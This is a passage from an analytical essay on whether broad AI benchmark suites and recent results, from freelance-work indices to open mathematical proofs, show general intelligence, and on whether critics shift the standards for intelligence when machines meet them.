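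The prediction fails if the thirteenth test requires skills from outside the pool, or if the system got its scores without using the skills, for instance by memorising answers. Scores on a real suite therefore predict performance on the tasks we care about only if those tasks draw on the same skills as the benchmarks, and if the system acquired those skills rather than something narrower.

The general factor can't settle this, because Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers pay for all of that work because customers want models that can do many things. Even a collection of dispatchers would show a general factor if richer laboratories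 could afford better specialists in every field.

The second factor is weak evidence for the contingent world, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Anthropic had concentrated on programming, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. But a developer's priorities could also make a model better in some areas than in others even if most of its ability were general.

### Release dates, size and training data

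Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, which makes any two benchmarks correlate. METR's time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and the later model would beat the earlier one on practically any test. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* page reports a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and programming, with the caveat that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations.

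How much of the correlation could this explain? Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, found that release date alone explained 35% of the variance between systems on eight new benchmarks. Suppose it explains 35% of the variance on each of two tests that correlate at 0.73. Among models of the same age, the correlation would then be

(0.73 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.58

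which is lower but still substantial. If release date explained 64%, the correlation would fall to 0.25. The figures come from different collections of models, so this is only a rough guide, but release dates probably account for a good part of the general factor and not all of it.

Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general score and its number of parameters, so size explains about 29% of the variance in that score. If adding parameters makes a model better at many unrelated tasks, then size is one cause of general ability and a less serious confound than the correlation suggests. Release date is harder to interpret because it reflects everything developers improved over the years, including their preparation for particular benchmarks.

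Language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and Krakauer suggests that this could produce the correlations without any shared mechanism of reasoning. A model that had learned more of the text would know more law, history and programming. Its scores would predict performance well on tasks that the text covers well, but poorly on tasks that depend on, say, the unwritten procedures of a particular hospital.

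Krakauer also reports that the general factor has weakened. It explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models to reason at length. This would fit the contingent world, with laboratories increasingly specialising in particular skills. However, four models are far too few to establish a trend, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

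### Separating generality from capability

A general factor describes a population, so it can't be used to judge whether any one system is general. Hernández-Orallo points out that a correlation between tests depends on the tests and on who takes them. He also notes that a system can raise its average on a suite by adding tricks for some tasks without improving on the rest.

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, propose a measure for individuals. They first arrange tasks by difficulty h, then plot ψ(h), the share of tasks at each difficulty that the system gets right. Capability is the area under this curve:

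Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Generality depends on the curve's shape. A fully general system solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, so its curve drops like a step. To measure how far a system departs from this, they calculate its spread,

S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

and define generality as 1/S.

For example, suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One system solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it. Its capability is 5 and M is 12.5, so its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0 and its generality is infinite. A second system solves half the tasks at every level, perhaps because it solves every number puzzle but no word puzzle. Its capability is also 5, but M is 25, so its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and its generality is only 0.2. If the tasks were spread evenly over the difficulties, both systems would have the same average score.

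The measure identifies some real specialists. On a test of continuing letter series, two simple programs that looked for arithmetic progressions scored high for capability but were less general than most of the 48 people tested. They solved some hard series that fitted their pattern and failed at easy ones that didn't. The measure can also show generality where there is no general factor. In a maze test with 496 participants, no factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, but some individuals were very general.

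The measure is less useful for a system that has mastered a suite. It detects specialisation only through failures on easy tasks, and such a system solves every task. The system's spread is therefore zero, whether it is a single versatile model or a dispatcher that sends each benchmark to a different specialist. Comparing different benchmarks also requires a common scale of difficulty, and a poor choice of scale could make a specialist look general.

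### Predicting the scores that are missing

If benchmarks draw on a few shared skills, a model's scores on some should predict its scores on others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Where they had complete sets of scores, two factors explained more than 90% of the variance. They then hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest, with a median error of 4.6 percentage points.

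They also simulated the release of new models by predicting the scores of each of 27 models using only data from earlier models and a few of its own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one of the model's own scores and 4.8 with five. Some of this improvement is automatic, because they counted the scores they already had as perfect predictions. Even so, a model's scores on a few benchmarks are evidently a good guide to its scores on the others.

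This result supports the case for broad suites, but it isn't yet evidence about tasks that developers haven't prepared for. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid the scores only from their statistical method. The developers knew the benchmarks and published most of the scores themselves. The method also includes a benchmark only if at least eight models have scores on it. The predictions would also succeed if developers prepared for every popular benchmark.

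Benchmark scores can also predict performance on more complex tasks. Ruan and colleagues used simple question-and-answer benchmarks to predict how well models would perform as agents, taking a series of steps towards a goal. They accurately predicted the performance of the much stronger GPT-4 from the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5. Programming skill was the best predictor. This is somewhat better evidence of transfer, because developers at that time had put less work into agents than into answering questions.

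In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated 16,108 questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of social science a question requires, and used the ratings to predict which questions each of 15 models would get right. They measured accuracy as the chance that the method gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

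| Questions to predict | Average | GPT-4o | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks used to build the predictor | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| From other tasks | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| From other benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The predictions became less reliable as the material became less familiar, and reliability fell more for o1, the best model in the study, than for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the limited variety of their 63 tasks. If they are right, a broader suite would give better predictions, which supports the defenders' view. But the decline also means that the predictions' accuracy on tasks like those in the suite overstates their accuracy on tasks unlike them.

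Results for newer systems are similar. In Shan and colleagues' data on 44 recent systems, published scores on other benchmarks correctly predicted which of two systems would do better on a given benchmark 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) reports that, among 12 benchmarks for AI that deals with the physical world, some can be predicted well from the other 11 and some only poorly. A hard-to-predict benchmark may measure a distinct skill, or its scores may be noisy.

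*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compares models' scores on the first two versions of ARC-AGI with their ratings on LMArena, a site where people choose between answers from two models, and with their scores on practical tasks such as answering questions and programming. Models that did better on ARC-AGI often did no better on the other measures. The paper concludes that intelligence benchmarks are poor guides to what users care about, and recommends measuring how broadly and reliably models perform.

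The finding counts against ARC-AGI as a general measure of ability but has little bearing on broad suites, because both versions contain only grid puzzles. Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention a more varied test, MixEval, whose scores correlate much better with ratings on the same voting site, at 0.96. It consists of existing benchmark questions chosen to resemble what people ask on the web. The site's ratings are also an imperfect measure of ability, because voters may prefer a confident answer to a correct one.

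### Paid freelance work

Most of these predictions are about results on other benchmarks, which may also be poor guides to what people want from AI. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that systems with strong benchmark scores are often not reliably useful in fields such as education, healthcare and software. Checking this requires tasks that resemble real work more closely than exam questions do.

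The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural drawings, animated videos, computer games and data analysis. The median project took a person more than 11 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

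In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November 2026. The rise is too large to be due to chance, since the standard error of the later score is about 3 points. Most of these projects were far beyond any agent a year earlier. A freelancer who could do two-fifths of them, across so many professions, would be extraordinary.

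Anthropic's table also shows that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came close to the ceiling of both FrontierMath's hardest tier and ARC-AGI-3's set of unfamiliar games, succeeded on only about 21% of the freelance projects. Fable 5.2 scored slightly lower than Astra on ARC-AGI-3 but about twice as high on the freelance projects. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 are not a broad suite, and many of the projects require design or video software that neither tests. Still, this is direct evidence that strong results on abstract problems can be a poor guide to practical work.

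The index has an advantage over most suites because its tasks come from work that clients paid for, so researchers had less freedom to pick whatever was easy to score. It is therefore closer to a sample from a real population of tasks, although it leaves out all physical work and work such as tutoring that requires a continuing exchange with the client.

But the index is also a fixed set of projects, and developers have known since October 2025 what kinds it contains. They can't train on its private projects, but they can hire freelancers to produce thousands of similar ones, and anyone selling an AI for freelance work has good reason to do so. The rise to 41.3% therefore shows that models have become much better at this kind of work, but not how much they would have improved if nobody had prepared them for it. New projects from professions that the index doesn't cover would be a better test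 of that.

### Problems with no answer key

Open mathematical problems have no answer key to memorise, and a developer can't write a program around a solution that nobody knows.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946. The conjecture limits how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and Erdős showed that a suitable grid gives slightly more. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε above zero, the largest possible number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The model proved this false for some fixed ε. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

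Flawed questions or generous marking can't explain this result, and blind search is unlikely to explain at least one similar discovery. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is a long-standing claim about when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed. The mathematician Terence Tao observed in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that people can check the counterexample very quickly but would be highly unlikely to find it by brute force.

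In Chollet's terms, these are successes in situations that neither the system nor its developers had encountered, so they rule out the claim that AI systems can only reproduce solutions from their training data. But they don't give us a success rate, because companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom list the ones they fail on. An announcement might look the same whether the model had solved one in ten of the open problems it tried or one in ten thousand.

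The proofs also show transfer only within mathematics, and similar results in theoretical computer science would extend this only to a neighbouring field. In both fields, trained people can check whether an answer is correct, and software often can too. This makes the results trustworthy, but it also makes mathematics unusually easy to train for, since a developer can let a model attempt millions of problems and reward the proofs that pass. AlphaProof was trained this way, and it only proves theorems. A system could therefore prove a new theorem and still be incapable outside mathematics.

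For the same reason, the proofs provide little evidence about how well a model would do at work where answers are harder to check, such as running a school, negotiating a contract or deciding whether a witness is telling the truth. The same is true of tasks that take months and depend on other people's reactions. A general-purpose model that solves an open problem may well be good at some of these things too, but one would have to test it on them to find out.

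## Whether standards for intelligence shift when machines meet them

Critics can always ask a system to pass one more test, and AI researchers have complained for decades that they do this out of habit, treating a task as a mark of intelligence until a machine can do it and as a trick afterwards. If the complaint is fair, some objections to benchmark suites may be excuses. But critics may also have changed their minds for a good reason, such as learning that a test was easier to pass without intelligence than they had thought.

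### The AI effect

Writers call this habit the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck described it in *Machines Who Think*, a history of the field (second edition, 2004). She wrote that whenever someone got a computer to do something new, such as playing good draughts, critics replied that this wasn't thinking. She also noticed an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb AI's successes, leaving AI researchers with the problems they haven't solved. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said in *Wired* in 2002 that once people understand how a piece of AI works, they call it just computation.

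The best-known version is Tesler's theorem, named after the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) gives it as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler, who dated the remark to about 1970, later said he had been talking about intelligence, which he described as whatever machines haven't done yet. Hofstadter's wording is about the label of a research field, which can change for practical reasons. People stopped calling text recognition AI when it became ordinary engineering, and nobody had to decide whether it was intelligent. Only Tesler's own wording implies that people change the standard for intelligence.

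These writers reported what they had heard and gave examples of abilities that were no longer considered signs of intelligence, but none of them counted cases. A proper test would start with a list of abilities that people called signs of intelligence before any machine had them, then check how many were still called that afterwards. Even chess hasn't entirely lost that status. Most of us still think a grandmaster must be clever, but after Deep Blue people changed what they inferred from a machine playing well.

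### Experiments on what people call essential

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin published the main controlled experiments in 2023. They asked a slightly different question, whether news about AI changes what people consider essential to being human.

*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes a study that began with 20 human attributes. AI seemed to share ten of them, such as using logic, using language and recognising faces. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love. The 200 people surveyed rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

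In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees. They then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher. Santoro and Monin ran three more experiments, bringing the total to 5,111 participants across five studies. One examined whether people were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Another found that just mentioning AI advances produced the effect.

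With samples this large, even a small effect can be statistically significant. For two groups of 400, the standard error of the difference between their average ratings is √(1/400 + 1/400) ≈ 0.07 standard deviations. A difference of about 0.14 standard deviations would therefore be significant, although it would be hard to notice in conversation.

Santoro and Monin had also expected people who read about AI to downgrade the attributes it shares with humans. People gave more weight to attributes that machines lacked, but Santoro and Monin report in their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that participants still considered attributes such as logic and language just as essential to being human. This counts against the simplest version of the AI effect, in which an ability loses its importance once a machine has it.

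The experiments also don't show that anyone changed their standard for intelligence. A person who reads about AI and decides that love is central to being human doesn't necessarily think that a machine must love to be intelligent. The experiments took place in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar, so people who now use them every day may react differently.

Later studies have had mixed results. *Moving the Goal Posts* examines how people judge art. After ChatGPT's release, contributors to Reddit art forums and critics on the website Artnet gave more weight to criteria that don't apply to AI. This comparison is weak evidence on its own because many other things changed in the same period, but an experiment supports it. People gave such criteria more weight when rating a human-made sculpture if they had first evaluated an AI-made one.

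By contrast, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, found that people rated the ability to act and the ability to feel as less uniquely human after seeing a language model's answers. The 133 participants, who were questioned before and after, also rated their own abilities more highly the second time. Some of the change may have come from answering the same questions twice.

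These studies make it plausible that AI's progress affects what ordinary people value. We can't infer from them whether a particular researcher who rejects a benchmark is being defensive, because none of them examined what would show that a machine is intelligent.

### Protecting a conclusion or learning about a test

A critic might have said in 1990 that only an intelligent machine could beat the world chess champion, and in 1998 that chess doesn't require intelligence after all. The critic may have been protecting the belief that machines can't be intelligent. If that belief is true, nothing a machine does can require intelligence, so each success just removes another task from the list of those thought to require it. But the critic may also have learned that chess can be played well without intelligence.

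In the book that popularised Tesler's theorem, Hofstadter guessed that programs able to beat anyone at chess would be "programs of general intelligence" rather than exclusively chess players. Deep Blue proved him wrong, because it could play only chess. Anyone who had agreed with him then had to stop treating mastery of chess as proof of general intelligence, whatever they felt about machines.

Chollet thinks that people who complain about moving goalposts often confuse the intelligence of a system with that of its builders. Creating a champion chess program took a great deal of intelligence, but most of it belonged to the engineers, so people can deny that the program is intelligent without changing their standards. This explanation is more convincing for programs built by hand than for a model that learned thousands of skills from text, because the model's developers did not work out each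 skill themselves.

The two kinds of critic can be hard to tell apart, because a reasonable doubter should also think less of a test when a machine passes it. Suppose a doubter and a believer each think a test is equally likely to be sound or weak. A non-general system has a 5% chance of passing a sound test and a 60% chance of passing a weak one, while a general system has a 90% chance of passing either. The doubter gives a certain system a 1% chance of being general, and the believer gives it 50%. The system passes, and both apply Bayes' rule.

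| | System is general: before | System is general: after | Test is weak: before | Test is weak: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubter | 1% | 2.7% | 50% | 91% |
| Believer | 50% | 73% | 50% | 61% |

The doubter has nearly concluded, without any mistake in reasoning, that the test was weak. So losing confidence in a test after a machine passes it is not alone a sign of bad faith. But the 91% depends heavily on the doubter's original view of the system and gives the believer no reason to agree. To persuade the believer, the doubter needs separate evidence that the test is weak, such as an account of how the system passed it.

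### The dispute in *Nature*

This disagreement became public in February 2026, when *Nature* published the article by Chen and colleagues, four researchers then at the University of California San Diego. They argue that general intelligence best explains the range of things language models can do. They also call it dogmatic to keep revising a hypothesis after each success so that it always predicts failure just beyond what the models have achieved.

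They judge machines by increasingly demanding levels of evidence, as Erika Johnson describes in an article for the university. The lowest level is adequate conversation. They think language models have reached it, and a separate group at the university found that judges in a Turing Test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The next level includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. They think the best models have reached this too. They don't require the highest level, revolutionary scientific discovery, because hardly any humans achieve it and we still consider humans generally intelligent.

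Suppose a system passes five tests, each with an independent 50% chance of being weak. Each pass multiplies the odds that the system is general by 0.9/0.325, or about 2.8, so five passes raise the probability for the doubter in the example from 1% to 62%. A doubter who accepts the other numbers but still says 1% is being dogmatic. But if the tests share a flaw, so that either all five are weak or none is, the same five passes raise the probability only to about 13%.

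Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether the tests share a flaw. One possible flaw is that developers knew about all of them and could train for them. This explains less when models also solve problems that nobody had solved before. If the supposed flaw is instead that a single model can learn law, mathematics and conversation from text, that ability begins to look like general intelligence, at least in breadth.

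In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus answer that success on benchmarks, even across many tasks, is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. They think benchmarks are easily gamed and leave out much of the real world. Their example is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that exploited superficial conversational cues and gullible judges, and that some people credited with passing the Turing Test. The case is evidence that short conversations with non-experts are a weak test, whatever one's view of language models.

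They also argue that similar behaviour can have different causes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, even ones they hadn't seen before. This did not show that the pigeons could reason flexibly about anything else. More recently, researchers asked people and language models to judge the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often agreed, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers. The second example is more useful because researchers could test newer models for the same difference in behaviour.

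Some of their other evidence is less persuasive. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but productivity gains also depend on how quickly businesses adopt AI. They play down AI solutions to Erdős's problems as the product of rapid search and recombination, and note that some of these problems remained open because they were obscure. Obscurity is a less plausible explanation for the unit distance conjecture, which mathematicians had known about since 1946.

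Chen and colleagues think critics keep raising the standard for intelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that people who equate it with broad performance on benchmarks have lowered the standard. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen and colleagues start from the informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. That definition emphasises breadth, while their critics emphasise transfer. A model could have one without the other, so some of the disagreement is about what each side means by "general".

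In the comments on that page, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that a lookup table like Block's could in principle meet Chen and colleagues' definition too. He also argues that how a system came about is legitimate evidence. We can usually recognise fruit in a shop at a glance, but should look more closely if we know that many people have been making convincing imitations. This is a good reply to the charge that judging machines differently from people is mere bias.

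Maudlin also says that language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good output need not be larger than the visible universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. When asked whether excellent performance alone could ever convince him, he said no. Evidence about how a system works could still change his mind, but no benchmark result could do so by itself.

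Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, sets a standard that seems impossible to meet. In another letter to *Nature*, he argues that the known mechanism by which language models generate text sufficiently explains their behaviour, and that establishing AGI would require evidence of behaviour this mechanism alone can't fully explain. But everything a computer program does, however intelligent it may be, results from its mechanism and inputs. If neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely, people would fail the same test. Vannacci may have meant that a simple explanation makes a more ambitious one unnecessary. In that case the simple explanation would have to cover which problems a model can solve and why, but nobody yet has a detailed account of how these abilities emerged, as Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, points out.

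### Announcements that AGI had arrived

The argument spread beyond universities in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived." Neither gave a definition or named a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, so nobody can check whether Astra met their standard. Both also lead companies that profit from enthusiasm about AI.

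The society, an association of researchers in the field, therefore judged Astra against tests that others had proposed. Astra had nearly mastered the hardest tier of FrontierMath and, with one of two harnesses, the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Its scores were much lower on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use (72.6%), Humanity's Last Exam with tools (57.2%), and AutomationBench (41.4%).

Many of the older proposals involve quite different tasks. Besides Wozniak's coffee test, they include the robot student test, which requires a machine to earn a university degree, and Nilsson's employment test, which requires it to do the jobs that people are paid to do. Nobody had evaluated Astra directly on several of the proposed dimensions. For the Turing Test, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

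The society also warns against crediting one system with what another has done. Around the time of these announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how liquids and gases flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to translate it into a form that software could check, and to verify it. The proof is strong evidence of what OpenAI's models can do together, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found it.

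The society concludes that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Without such a test, it is easy to move the standard in either direction. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, notes that the field used to redefine the boundary between humans and machines with every advance to keep them apart, whereas the leading laboratories now try to remove it. He adds that, by some older definitions, AGI arrived years ago.

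Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, defends one of those older definitions, which separates generality from level of ability. In his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. He and Peter Norvig had already argued in 2023 that AGI was here, so he did not lower his standard to fit Astra.

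Two pioneers of AGI research told Musser that current systems still fall short. Joscha Bach said a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than a human, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. No human meets that standard, so failing it can't show that a system lacks the general intelligence humans have. Ben Goertzel said Astra helped him work faster but lacked a creative spark. He may well be right, but no one can test for the spark until he says what a system with it could do.

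Bach's emphasis on efficient learning is older than these systems, and Chollet defended a version of it in 2019. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year. This is true of skill at chess, but the difference in learning time is relevant to how well each would learn another game.

### When a change of standard is justified

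In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro proposes identifying scepticism that no longer responds to evidence by asking sceptics what a system would have to do to change their minds. Their answer should be a test that someone could run, fixed before the results arrive, and passing it should also count as evidence of intelligence in a human or an animal. He accepts that revising a single benchmark can be reasonable, but becomes suspicious when every success is met with a new objection.

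His requirements deal mostly with the new standard. To judge whether someone was right to abandon the old standard, we also need to know what was wrong with it. Three questions cover both standards.

1. **Did the critic state the standard beforehand?** A doubt that someone raised before a machine passed the test can't be a reaction to the result.
2. **Is there independent evidence of a flaw in the old test?** It should convince someone who has no settled opinion about whether machines can be intelligent. Contaminated questions, a known shortcut or a failure on an easy variant would all qualify.
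3. **Could a system pass the new test?** The critic should be able to describe a result that would count as success, and it should be one that a system might plausibly achieve.

A critic who fails the first question isn't necessarily being evasive, since nobody can foresee every flaw in a test. But that critic needs an especially good answer to the second.

Those who stopped treating chess as a test of general intelligence had given little warning beforehand that a chess champion might be good for nothing else. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon expected a successful chess machine to reveal the core of human intellect, and Hofstadter made a similar prediction two decades later. There were some early doubts, including Newell's remark in 1973 that no task is universal, but these hardly amounted to a clear warning.

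The answer to the second question makes up for this. Deep Blue's designers published an account of how it worked, and anyone could see that it had no means of playing even draughts. This is a limit on what the machine could do. The common complaint that Deep Blue used brute force instead of real understanding is much weaker, because the people who make it don't say what brute force prevents. A machine that could learn any job by brute force would be very impressive.

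Many researchers who moved on from chess as a test of intelligence chose new tests that machines could pass and later did, including Go and the Atari games, so they were justified in changing the standard. Someone who rejected chess as a test only to demand "genuine understanding", with no way of detecting it, was evading the issue, even though they were right about Deep Blue.

The ten-task test by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, does much better on the first question. They proposed it at the end of 2024 as a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. In brief, the tasks are:

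1. follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it accurately
2. read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text
3. write engaging short biographies without obvious inventions
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
5. write persuasive legal briefs without making up cases
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
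7. write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
8. write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
9. make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
10. translate any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that software can check

According to the AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage would treat success on at least eight of their criteria as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. When Huang announced that AGI had arrived, Marcus referred back to these criteria instead of inventing new ones.

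There is also a real chance that an AI will pass the test. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the tenth task, and its ARC-AGI-3 scores are relevant to the fourth, though a full video game is much larger than one of that benchmark's puzzles. Success on other tasks is more open to argument. Judges have to decide whether a screenplay deserves an Oscar, for example, and they could raise their standard without others, or even themselves, noticing.

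The test is too hard by Gilestro's requirement that a standard should also work for people. Hardly anyone could do eight of these things. Only seven of the tasks don't require a book, a screenplay or a discovery of prize-winning quality, so a system would have to produce at least one of those to reach eight. Success could still be good evidence, but failure is uninformative because a system with the general intelligence of an ordinary person would also fail.

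How well passing the test would indicate general intelligence depends partly on how AI passes it. The tasks have been public since 2024, so developers can prepare for them, and in that respect the list is a small fixed suite. Using new films, novels and games prevents memorised answers, but not training aimed at films, novels and games in general. It also matters whether one system has to complete eight tasks or several systems can share them, since a collection of specialists could do the latter. Critics may want to raise these objections if AI passes, but the objections would be more convincing if critics raised them before the result and said which additional tasks they would accept as a check.
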